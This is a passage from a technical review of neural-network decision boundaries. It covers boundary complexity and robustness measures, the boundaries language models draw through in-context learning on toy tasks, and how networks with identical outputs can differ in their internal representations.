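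Lei and colleagues object to treating curvature as a cause of poor generalisation, because hard tasks produce both curved boundaries and more errors. They propose defining a boundary's complexity by how much of the training set is needed to reproduce it. If a network trained on a well-chosen 30% of the examples disagrees with the original on 8% of inputs, the boundary has a complexity of (0.08, 0.3). They argue that adversarial training makes boundaries more complex by this definition, because more of the examples help determine where the boundary lies.

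*ROBY* (2020) likewise holds that handling adversarial examples requires a much more complicated boundary. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) concludes nearly the opposite, that a robust network's boundary should be "simpler in some sense". Its evidence is that the boundary's direction varies less from image to image in robust networks than in normal ones. These claims can all be true, because whether a boundary is simple depends on how one measures simplicity. A boundary can face only a few directions and still depend on many training examples.

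### Comparing networks of equal accuracy

More accurate networks usually do better on altered images too, so a measure that tracks accuracy will also seem to predict robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) offers a way to remove this effect. It first estimates a baseline, the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from a network with a given standard accuracy. Then

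effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − baseline for the network's standard accuracy

Suppose one network scores 80% on standard data and 75% on shifted data, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on shifted data, but if the baseline predicts 70% for the first and 80% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points. A boundary measure adds information about robustness if it predicts these differences from the baseline.

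Guan and Loew, Burfitt and colleagues, and Lei and colleagues compared their measures mainly with test accuracy, so their experiments cannot show whether the measures predict anything beyond it. The best evidence on that question comes from work on boundary thickness. Yang and colleagues extended mixup, which blends pairs of training images, into noisy mixup, which also blends images with random noise and gives pure noise its own class. The table compares noisy mixup on CIFAR-10 with ordinary mixup and with a version that has the noise class but never blends noise with photographs. The transferred attack uses adversarial examples made for another network, and the direct attack uses examples made for the network being tested.

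| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% |
| Mixup with separate noise class | 95.3% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 4.4% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% |

Networks trained with noisy mixup had thicker boundaries than those trained with mixup, and were less accurate on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones. Their effective robustness, which is their accuracy on corrupted images beyond what their clean accuracy predicts, is at least 5.1 points higher, provided that the predicted accuracy rises with clean accuracy. In this comparison, ranking the networks by boundary thickness gives the correct order for robustness, while ranking them by clean accuracy gives the wrong one.

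This does not show that thickness caused the improvement. Adding the noise class without blending accounts for 3.6 of the 5.1 points gained on corrupted images, and some of those corruptions are noise. Training on noise could have made the boundary thicker and, separately, helped the network with noisy images.

Another experiment comes closer to comparing networks of equal accuracy. Yang and colleagues altered training images until a source network misclassified them, relabelled them with the wrong classes, and trained a new network on the result. The new network can do well on normal test images only if the alterations contain features that are useful for classification but easy to disrupt. Alterations made using source networks with thicker boundaries contained fewer such features. The two most accurate source networks, trained normally and with mixup, had test accuracies of 94.3% and 93.8%,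 so accuracy does not explain the difference between them. However, the experiment compared only four training methods, and it measured a property of the alterations, which is an indirect sign of robustness.

Later evidence is less favourable. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), Kim and colleagues showed in 2023 that several robustness measures, including boundary thickness, each capture only some aspects of robustness. Many boundary-based measures also rely on generating adversarial examples, as *RDI* (2025) points out. A measure that uses an attack is guaranteed to agree to some extent with accuracy under a similar attack, so accuracy on corrupted photographs is a more independent test.

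The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained would suit such a test well, because their accuracy was almost the same on ordinary photographs but varied much more on pixelated ones. If thickness or volume predicted which copies were most accurate on the pixelated photographs, it would add information that accuracy on ordinary photographs does not provide. Rescaling each network's scores to the same average confidence before measuring thickness would also help, because any remaining predictive power could not then come from overall confidence alone.

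## What boundaries do language models draw on toy tasks?

The networks described so far learn a task by adjusting their weights. A large language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can also learn a task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The prompt lists labelled examples followed by one unlabelled input, and the model's next word is its label for that input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

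Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used it to plot the boundaries of language models on toy tasks. Their prompt asks for the label of a pair of numbers. It gives examples, such as 64 and 24 with the label "Bar" and 96 and 49 with the label "Foo", and ends with a new pair. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Comparing the logits ℓ of the two label words gives an ordinary two-class score:

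f(x) = ℓ_Foo(x) − ℓ_Bar(x)

For models available only through a company's service, the researchers used the generated word, which gives the predicted class but not the score.

The classifier is the model together with its list of examples, so the same weights can produce different boundaries when the examples change. The method also needs a fixed set of labels. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) tries to extend decision boundaries to ordinary text generation, which has no such set.

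### Accurate but fragmented

Zhao and colleagues generated three kinds of task with scikit-learn: two roughly linearly separable clusters, concentric circles and two moons. They tested Llama, Mistral and GPT models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five open models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. Each plot took 2,500 queries, one for each point on a 50 by 50 grid, and each query repeated the full list of examples. Separately, they measured accuracy on 100 test points and averaged it over five runs.

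Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples. It rose about as fast for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as for a small neural network and a polynomial-kernel SVM (which can draw curved boundaries) trained on the same points. But with 128 examples, the language models' boundaries were ragged, and islands of one class appeared inside the other, even on the linear task. Llama 2 7B still had fragmented regions with 256 examples. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but their boundaries were not clearly smoother, and GPT-4o's regions were fragmented too.

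Like the tunnel through the ring, these islands may lower accuracy only slightly. If the test points covered the plot evenly, 25 isolated misclassified grid points out of 2,500 would lower accuracy by about one percentage point.

The researchers judged smoothness by eye, whereas Somepalli and colleagues counted regions for image networks. The plots are therefore good evidence that fragments exist but weaker evidence about which models have more of them. The researchers also plotted Llama 3 8B's decision boundaries on six text-classification tasks and again saw irregular regions. But they first reduced each text to two coordinates and gave the model only those numbers, so this is another test on number pairs, and the projection may have distorted the data.

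### What moves the boundary

Shuffling the examples in the prompt changes the boundary. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same 32 examples in five orders and got five visibly different plots. An SVM's boundary, by contrast, does not depend on the order of its training examples. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) later found in *Masks Can Be Distracting* that position also matters in word puzzles. They mixed 10 useful examples with 40 irrelevant ones and moved the useful block around the prompt. Accuracy changed with the block's position, both in ordinary language models and in diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The diffusion models did best when the useful examples came right before the question.

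The label words also affect the boundary. When "Foo" and "Bar" were exchanged, some of the predicted classes flipped. If the names were arbitrary, the exchange would only have swapped the answers and left the boundary in place. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to what the models had already learned about the words. For example, suppose a model has a bias of 0.5 towards "Foo", whatever the examples. The boundary then lies where the examples favour "Bar" by 0.5, and exchanging the names moves it to the other side of the line where the examples favour neither label.

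Numerical precision had a more local effect. To save memory, the researchers ran the open models with weights stored in 8 bits. Reducing this to 4 bits in Llama 2 7B changed the predicted class in some areas, even around labelled examples. Predictions changed most where the 8-bit model gave each class a probability of about 50%.

### What smooths it

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) did not smooth the boundaries when the training data were just the 128 examples from the prompt. Models fine-tuned on 1,000 synthetic tasks, each linear, circular or moon-shaped, drew much smoother boundaries on test tasks. For each training task, the model saw between 8 and 128 labelled points and learned to predict the labels of the rest. The test tasks had less separation between the clusters, a smaller gap between the circles and noisier moons than the training tasks.

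Whether training smoothed the boundary depended on which layers the researchers trained. In Llama 3 8B, training only the last layer, which turns the final activities into logits, left the boundary ragged. Training only the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, made it smoother, and so did training the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. This fits the division of a network into a representation and a final linear layer. If the representation gives neighbouring inputs very different final activities, retraining the linear layer may not smooth the boundary.

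In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues froze the middle of a Llama model and attached new, untrained parts. They got a smoother boundary when they added an input part that took raw numbers instead of text than when they added only an output part. The frozen layers could therefore support a smooth boundary once their input changed, so the fragments in the original plots do not show that those layers could not compute one.

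Fine-tuning on linear tasks alone also smoothed the boundary on circles, moons and tasks with three or four classes. The model can't have learned the shape of a circle from straight lines, so the training must have improved something more general, such as how it compares coordinates or uses labelled examples.

Choosing better prompt examples improved the boundaries without training the language model further. In each round, some of the grid points where the model was least certain were labelled and added to the prompt. This gave smoother boundaries and higher test accuracy than adding the same number of random points. The labels came from a separate classifier trained on more data, so the method needs a reliable source of labels.

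### Why the regions break up

One explanation for the fragmented boundaries is that the model infers the wrong kind of rule. The effects of example order and label words support this, since neither should matter to a learner that treats the examples as an unordered set of points. But the labels do not require a straight boundary, since a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example fits them with a jagged one. The fragments may therefore reflect an inductive bias poorly suited to these tasks rather than a failure to use the examples.

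Another possible cause of the fragments is that numbers are written as text. A language model receives tokens rather than quantities, and 39 and 40 share no digits even though they are next to each other on a plot. According to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), Llama 2 and Mistral use one token per digit, while Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo have single tokens for multi-digit numbers. Zhao and colleagues found fragmented regions in all of these models, so neither way of splitting numbers can be the sole cause.

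A number's digits may matter however the model splits the number into tokens. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, each of which was a single token in these models. They then tried to predict the ratings from numerical distance, on a roughly logarithmic scale, and edit distance, the number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. On average, numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. Telling the models to treat the inputs as integers reduced the share explained by edit distance alone to 16%.

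By edit distance, 40 is closer to 49 than to 39, because changing 40 to 49 replaces one digit and changing it to 39 replaces two. A classifier that partly relied on shared digits could therefore change its answer abruptly between 39 and 40. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a related distortion inside several models between 9 and 10, where the number of digits changes. The distortion appeared even in Llama 3, which uses one token for each of these numbers.

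The smoother boundaries with raw numerical inputs fit this explanation, as do the smooth boundaries that Zhao and colleagues obtained from small transformers (the type of network behind these language models) trained from scratch on numerical inputs. But both kinds of network were also trained on classification tasks, so the change of input may not be the only reason the boundaries are smoother. A more direct test would add 5 to every coordinate in the prompt. A boundary based on distance would move by 5 with the data, while breaks caused by the digits would stay at multiples of ten.

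The fragments could also be noise where the model scores the two labels almost equally. The open models' scores involve no random sampling, so noise here means small, irregular changes in the score from one pair of numbers to the next. If the score rises by 0.1 per unit of distance from the boundary and the irregular changes reach 0.5 in either direction, fragments can appear up to 5 units from the boundary. If the score rose by 1 per unit, they could appear only within half a unit.

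The effect of 4-bit weights is consistent with this, but lower precision would flip close calls in any classifier, and it doesn't explain why the models have such wide areas of close calls or where the irregular changes come from. The way digits are tokenised could be one source, so noise and tokenisation may be parts of the same explanation. No experiment has separated their effects on these tasks.

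### Newer models

Apart from GPT-4o, the models in these plots were already small or dated by 2024 standards. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, with the same tasks and grid, on a model from 2025 or 2026, though two later studies come close to doing so.

Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained Microsoft's Phi-3 further on real tables and plotted its decision boundaries on synthetic data. The boundaries were still irregular and somewhat like those of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The researchers suspect the cause is the representation of data as text and the way language models learn from prompts. But their system also picks a new set of examples for each input, so neighbouring grid points can have different prompts, and this alone could make the boundary irregular.

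*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, on 20 two-feature tasks that included moons, circles, spirals and XOR. The prompt contained 60 examples, and the model labelled a 20 by 20 grid without tools, 100 points at a time. Each point's final label was the majority vote across ten runs, each with the grid points in a different order.

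The model's labels closely matched those of distance-based classifiers. A Gaussian process, which gives nearby examples more weight and produces a smooth score, agreed with the model on 91.6% of grid points. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%. Most disagreements with the Gaussian process lay near boundaries or in ambiguous areas. The best matches for a second model, Qwen3-235B, were also distance-based methods.

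This suggests that newer models place the broad regions sensibly, but it doesn't show that the fragments are gone. If each query has an independent 20% chance of giving a grid point the wrong label, a majority vote over ten queries reduces the error rate to about 3%, even if every tie goes the wrong way. Voting would therefore erase most islands caused by noise. The grid was also coarser than the one in the 2024 study, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has a jagged boundary, matched the model almost as well as the smooth method did.

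Garnelo and Czarnecki reject tokenisation as the reason language models do badly on tables, because rounding the numbers to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference. That test varied the length of the numbers in tables with more features, where the model was already performing poorly, so it doesn't rule out an effect of shared digits on a two-feature boundary. The close match with distance-based methods is better evidence that such an effect is small in Claude Opus 4.6.

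The researchers also spread two-feature tasks over up to 64 columns, each a random mixture of the original two features. The points still lay on a flat plane, and the accuracy of standard classifiers held steady or improved, but the language model's accuracy fell rapidly as columns were added. Its plots on toy tasks are therefore a poor guide to how it classifies wider tables.

### When the model writes a rule

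A model can also state a rule in words or code, and that rule has its own boundary. In a separate test, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 160 examples from each of the 20 tasks and asked for 40 predictions, an explanation and a formula. They compared the predictions and the formula's boundary with the true pattern by eye. Both matched in 6 tasks. In 4 others, the predictions largely matched but the formula did not, and in the remaining 10 neither matched. A stated rule is therefore unreliable evidence of how the model chose its labels. Stated rules and labels can agree more closely when the tasks involve logical rules about objects. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a language model's labels followed its own stated rule 96.3% of the time.

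Results change further if the model writes code. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared asking a model for labels directly with asking it for a program that produces them. In the second method, the model saw 100 labelled examples and wrote up to five Python programs. The researchers ran each program on another 100 examples and kept the one with the fewest errors.

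In one task, each input was a string of 100 bits, and the label depended on whether ten undisclosed positions contained an odd or even number of ones. GPT-5-Thinking, a reasoning model, labelled 47% of test strings correctly without tools and 79% with them. When asked for a program to do the labelling, it wrote programs that scored 50.4% if it had no tools while writing them and 100% if it did. The model therefore needed to try out its ideas as well as write a program. But for labels based on SHA-256, a function designed to look random, its programs did no better than chance.

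These inputs were strings, and no published study seems to have plotted a two-feature grid for a reasoning model that can run code. On a linear task, the boundary would probably be a perfectly straight line, because the model could write a program that returns "Foo" whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 100. In *Talking Trees* (2025), a language model similarly uses tools to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that then classifies inputs without the model. If each test compares one feature with a threshold, the boundary consists of horizontal and vertical segments.

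In both cases, the grid shows the boundary of the program or tree. The model's biases still affect which rule it writes, but the plot no longer shows how it handles individual number pairs. A model whose boundary is ragged when it labels points directly could have a straight one when it writes code from the same examples.

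## Can two networks draw the same boundary and still differ inside?

Two networks can draw the same boundary and still differ inside, and two inputs and two hidden units are enough to show it. Suppose a network has to compute x₁ − x₂, returning one class where x₁ is larger and the other where x₂ is larger, so its boundary is the line x₁ = x₂. The network is linear, meaning that each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of the inputs with no activation function. The weights of the last layer, called the readout, combine these outputs into the score x₁ − x₂.

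In the plain network, the hidden units copy the inputs, so the hidden activities are (x₁, x₂). The readout is (1, −1). The hidden activities for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.

The mixed network has the hidden activities (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and the readout (1, −2). Its score is

(x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂ = x₁ − x₂

This score equals the plain network's, so the boundary is the same. The input (1, 0) still produces (1, 0), but the input (0, 1) now produces (1, 1). These internal vectors are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.71. The two inputs therefore look unrelated inside the plain network but similar inside this one, and testing the outputs cannot distinguish the networks.

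### Any invertible change will do

Let the matrix W₁ hold the weights into the hidden units and W₂ the readout, so the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output does not change, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Setting Q to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the plain network into the mixed one. Q can rotate, stretch or skew the hidden activities by any amount, so every such network has infinitely many equivalents.

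Researchers often compare hidden layers with a representational similarity matrix. It has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the dot product of the hidden activities for two inputs. If each column of H holds the activities for one input, the matrix is

RSM = HᵀH

For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the plain network, and (1, 1) and (1, 2) in the mixed one. The matrix also determines the distances between inputs inside each network, and these two inputs are about 1.41 apart in the plain network and 1 apart in the mixed one. Rotating or reflecting all the activities together leaves the matrix unchanged, so it describes how a network arranges its inputs regardless of what each unit computes.

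Two networks can also have the same matrix but different boundaries. Giving the plain network the readout (1, 1) makes it compute x₁ + x₂. Its hidden activities stay the same, but its new boundary is perpendicular to the old one.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This appears to contradict the point above because the paper uses different definitions. It compares representations by what a readout could extract from them, and the readouts (1, −1) and (1, 1) draw on the same hidden activities. By that standard, if any linear readout is allowed, the plain and mixed networks also have equivalent representations despite their different geometry, since x₁ and x₂ can be recovered from both.

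### The set of all optimal solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible squared error on its training data. Their result requires a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. It holds for any training data, however the network was trained.

Invertible changes do not produce all of these solutions. A third network, the difference network, has the hidden activities (x₁ − x₂, 0) and the readout (1, 0). It also computes x₁ − x₂, but no invertible Q can turn the plain network into it, because its hidden layer discards x₁ + x₂. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce opposite hidden activities in this network, with a cosine similarity of −1. Braun and colleagues cover such cases by separating the input directions that matter for the task, those that vary in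 the data but do not matter for the task, and those that never appear in the data.

They then describe four kinds of solution with the same training error, three of which also minimise some further quantity. "Size" in the table means the sum of squares.

| Kind of solution | What it also minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
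| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activities on the training data plus size of the readout | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of all the weights | Unique |

To show how much freedom the first two kinds allow, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. Each item is a random input vector, and the network has to output the item's 31 properties. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. They found an optimal network whose hidden activities, plotted as an image, form the shape of an elephant. Its similarity matrix is highly structured, but the structure reflects the elephant rather than the hierarchy.

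In the last two kinds, the training data determine the hidden activities up to a rotation or reflection. The activities of individual units still look random, but the similarity matrix is always the same. With minimum representation norm, items closer together in the hierarchy produce more similar activities. With minimum weight norm, the matrix reflects both the hierarchy and accidental similarities between the random input vectors.

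This affects common ways of comparing networks, such as testing how well a linear regression predicts one network's hidden activities from another's. Although the plain network and the difference network compute the same function, the plain network's activities perfectly predict the difference network's, while the reverse prediction fails because the difference network has lost x₁ + x₂. The plain network's activities also perfectly predict those of the network that computes x₁ + x₂, which has a different function. In simulations on random tasks, Braun and colleagues found that the kind of solution affected these predictions more than whether the networks computed the same function.

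They also let networks drift at random among optimal solutions. A readout fitted to the initial hidden activities soon failed, although the networks' own outputs on the training data stayed optimal. You can see why in the toy networks, where applying the plain network's readout to the mixed network's activities gives (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = x₁, which is the wrong function.

### Why weight noise matters and input noise doesn't

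Real networks may not differ inside as much as they could, since some solutions could have practical advantages. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages: accuracy on new data, robustness to input noise and robustness to weight noise.

If independent noise with variance s² is added to x₁ and x₂, the output of any network that computes x₁ − x₂ has a noise variance of 2s², whatever its hidden layer does. Input noise can still favour some functions over others. If a third feature is always zero in training, a network that computes x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃ has the same training error, but noise in all three features gives its output a variance of 27s². Robustness to input noise therefore favours a weight of zero on x₃, as in the least-squares solutions, but leaves the hidden geometry of those solutions almost arbitrary.

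Generalisation error, the error on new data, also depends on the combined map W₂W₁ and not on how that map is split between the two layers. Braun and colleagues proved that even the optimal networks with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can have arbitrary representations of the training data.

Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each layer separately. Let a be the readout and h the hidden activities for an input of length 1. If every weight in a network with two hidden units receives independent noise of variance s², the variance of the output is

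s²(‖a‖² + ‖h‖²) + 2s⁴

The last term is negligible when s is small. For the input (0, 1), the plain network has ‖a‖² = 2 and ‖h‖² = 1, so the variance is about 3s². The mixed network has ‖a‖² = 5 and ‖h‖² = 2, so its variance is about 7s².

| Network | Hidden activities | Readout | Cosine similarity of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Output variance for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (x₁, x₂) | (1, −1) | 0 | about 3s² |
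| Mixed | (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | (1, −2) | 0.71 | about 7s² |
| Difference | (x₁ − x₂, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | about 2s² |

No network that computes x₁ − x₂ can do better than the difference network. For the input (0, 1) the output a·h has to be −1, and since ‖a + h‖² cannot be negative,

‖a‖² + ‖h‖² ≥ −2a·h = 2

The two sides are equal only if h = −a. For the input (1, 0), the same argument gives h = a. So a network with the lowest variance for both inputs must give them opposite hidden activities, with a cosine similarity of −1. The readout can point in any direction, so the representation is fixed up to rotation or reflection.

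Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, with suitably scaled noise in the weights, only solutions with minimum representation norm minimise the expected error. These solutions all share the same similarity matrix. They suggest that different networks may develop similar representations partly because training favours robustness to such noise. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, has a related effect. The squared weights add up to 4 in the plain network, 8 in the mixed one and 3 in the difference network. The minimum is about 2.83, for a rescaled version of the difference network.

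*A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear recurrent networks. Without noise, any invertible change of the hidden activities preserves performance. Noise favours particular directions and scales, which can greatly reduce the number of good solutions.

However, sensitivity to weight noise does not directly measure geometry. Multiplying the plain network's hidden activities by 10 and dividing its readout by 10 leaves the cosine similarity at 0 but raises the variance for (0, 1) from about 3s² to about 100s².

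### Nonlinear networks

Most networks apply an activation function to their hidden units, so an arbitrary Q no longer preserves the output. If the plain and mixed networks use ReLU units, they still agree when both inputs are positive, but for the input (1, −1) the plain network gives 1 and the mixed network gives 0. No complete description of the optimal solutions exists for nonlinear networks in general, so Braun and colleagues used simulations.

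One study trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. It then altered the network's weights until the hidden activities for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted class of every training image to stay the same. This shows that hidden activities can change greatly without changing those predictions, but the decision boundary could have moved between the images.

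Other changes preserve a ReLU network's output for every input. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, split a unit into two copies that each have half the outgoing weight, or add units whose outgoing weights are zero. Braun and colleagues applied these changes to networks trained from eight random starting points. As in the linear theory, none of the changes affected test error or robustness to input noise, but all made the networks more sensitive to weight noise. Splitting units increased this sensitivity the least, because noise in the two copies partly averages out.

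*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports that adding noise to the inputs during training changed the hidden geometry of nonlinear networks that learned a version of XOR. The noise also changed the function the networks computed, since their outputs became less certain near the class boundaries. This result is therefore consistent with the finding that input noise cannot distinguish between networks that compute the same function.

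In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved how much the known output-preserving changes can alter a network with one hidden layer. Each change adds, duplicates or rescales hidden features, or reverses one of these steps. Wider networks can be altered more. For ten inputs with at least nine features each, barring special coincidences, 44 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation between the network's similarity matrix and any chosen matrix as close as desired to 1 or −1 without changing the network's output.

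These are constructed networks, but the researchers also found differences that arose in training. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on a version of XOR with points at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The 296 that reached a very low loss fell into six groups. In idealised form and with d = x₂ − x₁, the scores of two of the groups are

symmetric: max(0, d) + max(0, −d) − 1

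lopsided: 2 max(0, d) − max(0, d + 2) + 1

The symmetric group had 83 networks and the lopsided group had 32. Both scores are zero at d = 1 and d = −1 and positive outside the strip between those lines, so the two formulas give the same boundary and the same label at every point.

In the symmetric network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both produce the activities (0, 0). The other two points, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are each a distance of 2 from (0, 0). In the lopsided network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both produce (0, 2), while (−1, 1) produces (2, 4) and (1, −1) produces (0, 0), which are about 2.83 and 2 away from (0, 2). Ordinary training therefore produced networks with different internal geometries but the same boundary, apart from small deviations from the formulas.

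Some networks in the other four groups had the score 1 − |x₁ + x₂|, whose boundary runs along the other diagonal, and they also classified all four points correctly. So on this toy task, networks with the same accuracy can have different boundaries, and even networks with the same boundary can have different representations.

Theiss and colleagues also proved that choosing the smallest weights can restore a unique similarity matrix in nonlinear networks, under conditions that all six groups meet. But the matrix is unique only for a given score, and the symmetric and lopsided scores differ where d is below −2. Even with the smallest weights, (1, 1) produces hidden activity in the lopsided network but none in the symmetric one. The boundary therefore doesn't determine the representation, even when the weights are known to be as small as possible.

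A network's scores for every input can reveal much more about how it works inside than its decision boundary can. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), Rolnick and Kording proved that, under certain conditions, these scores determine a ReLU network's weights up to reordering and rescaling of the units. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can give almost the same probabilities and still have dissimilar representations.

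### Do trained networks use this freedom?

Training may not reach all of these solutions, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision tasks, and report that networks with equal performance can have very different internal solutions. However, networks that perform equally well don't necessarily compute the same function, so some of these networks may also have behaved differently on other inputs.

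*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises a network during training if earlier networks' activities linearly predict its own. The resulting networks solved the same tasks with different representational geometry. The researchers needed a penalty to find these solutions, which suggests that standard training tends to produce networks with similar solutions.

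*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two networks that learned to separate the inside of an ellipse from the outside, both with about 99% accuracy. Same-numbered hidden units switch on or off along different lines in the two networks. This is weak evidence that the networks differ inside, because listing the same units in a different order would also produce such a mismatch.

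In one theoretical case, training removes networks' freedom to differ internally. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that deep linear networks of a certain type, trained with stochastic gradient descent, learn exactly the same representation up to rotation, even though most of the optimal solutions do not match in this way. In the proof, the match comes from the randomness of training. The result does not cover ordinary nonlinear classifiers.

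### What a boundary allows us to infer

Two networks with different boundaries label some input differently, so they compute different functions. Something inside them must differ too, but it may be only the readout, as in the networks that compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ from the same hidden activities.

Even if we could check every possible input and found that two networks draw the same boundary, this would not prove that their internal representations match. A matching boundary can be evidence of similar representations only when combined with other information, such as knowledge that the training method favours one solution.

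Changing the weights can reveal differences between networks that draw the same boundary. The plain and mixed networks both start with the boundary x₂ = x₁. Raising the first readout weight by 0.1 moves the plain network's boundary to x₂ = 1.1x₁. The same change in the mixed network gives the score 1.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ and moves its boundary to about x₂ = 1.22x₁.

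## What do networks with matching outputs show about good and bad internal structure?

The symmetric and lopsided XOR networks have the same boundary but different hidden activities, and that difference alone doesn't make either network better. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences can matter a great deal. They compare pairs of networks that produce the same picture. In each pair, people bred one network by choosing among pictures, and gradient descent trained the other to copy the final picture.

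### Networks that draw one picture

Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The inputs are the coordinates x and y, which run from −1 to 1, a multiple of the distance from the centre, and a constant. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position on a grid produces the picture. Researchers call this kind of network a compositional pattern-producing network. Its units mix several activation functions, including sine waves and the bell-shaped function

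G(z) = 2e^(−z²) − 1

which has the same value at z and −z. A unit that applies G to x therefore produces a pattern whose left and right halves match.

The method closely resembles plotting a toy classifier, as in TensorFlow Playground. Two coordinates determine the input, so one image shows the network's whole output, and a separate image for each hidden unit shows that unit's response. But the network predicts continuous numbers instead of classes (regression), so it has no decision boundary unless someone adds a threshold, such as half brightness.

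Training uses all 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, with no separate test set, so a very low error means the colours match across the whole grid. This is a stricter comparison than test accuracy or a shared boundary, but two matching networks could still differ outside the image.

### Breeding a skull and training a copy

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures, each generated by a neural network. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the software randomly altered the parents' networks to make the next 15. Users could publish a picture, and others could continue from it. Picbreeder used an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections as well as changing weights.

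Picbreeder had no target picture, so someone who started from an egg could end up with a teapot. In the ancestry of a well-known skull picture, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before any image looked like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network, whose connections skip layers, into a standard layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then trained a second network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reduce the squared error in its colours. The two networks' skull images look identical. The researchers repeated the process with a butterfly and an apple.

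The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the bred skull network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist to the output. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, because many units just pass on an earlier pattern. The trained network has far more patterns, many of them irregular and finely detailed, and the two sides of the skull do not match until the output layer.

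Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they gradually changed one weight while keeping the others fixed and redrew the picture. In the bred skull network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the bred apple network, one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. Sweeps of the trained skull network distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

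### Fractured and entangled

A picture with a single row of pixels is enough to show what Kumar and colleagues think is wrong with the trained networks. Let T(z) = max(0, 1 − 4|z|), which is a narrow spike at zero. Two formulas draw a pair of eyes at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5:

shared: T(|x| − 0.5)

split: T(x − 0.5) + T(x + 0.5)

The shared formula and the split formula give the same value at every x. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the shared formula moves both eyes outward, and the picture stays symmetrical. In the split formula, changing either 0.5 moves only one eye. The split formula is fractured because it stores the position of the eyes in two disconnected places.

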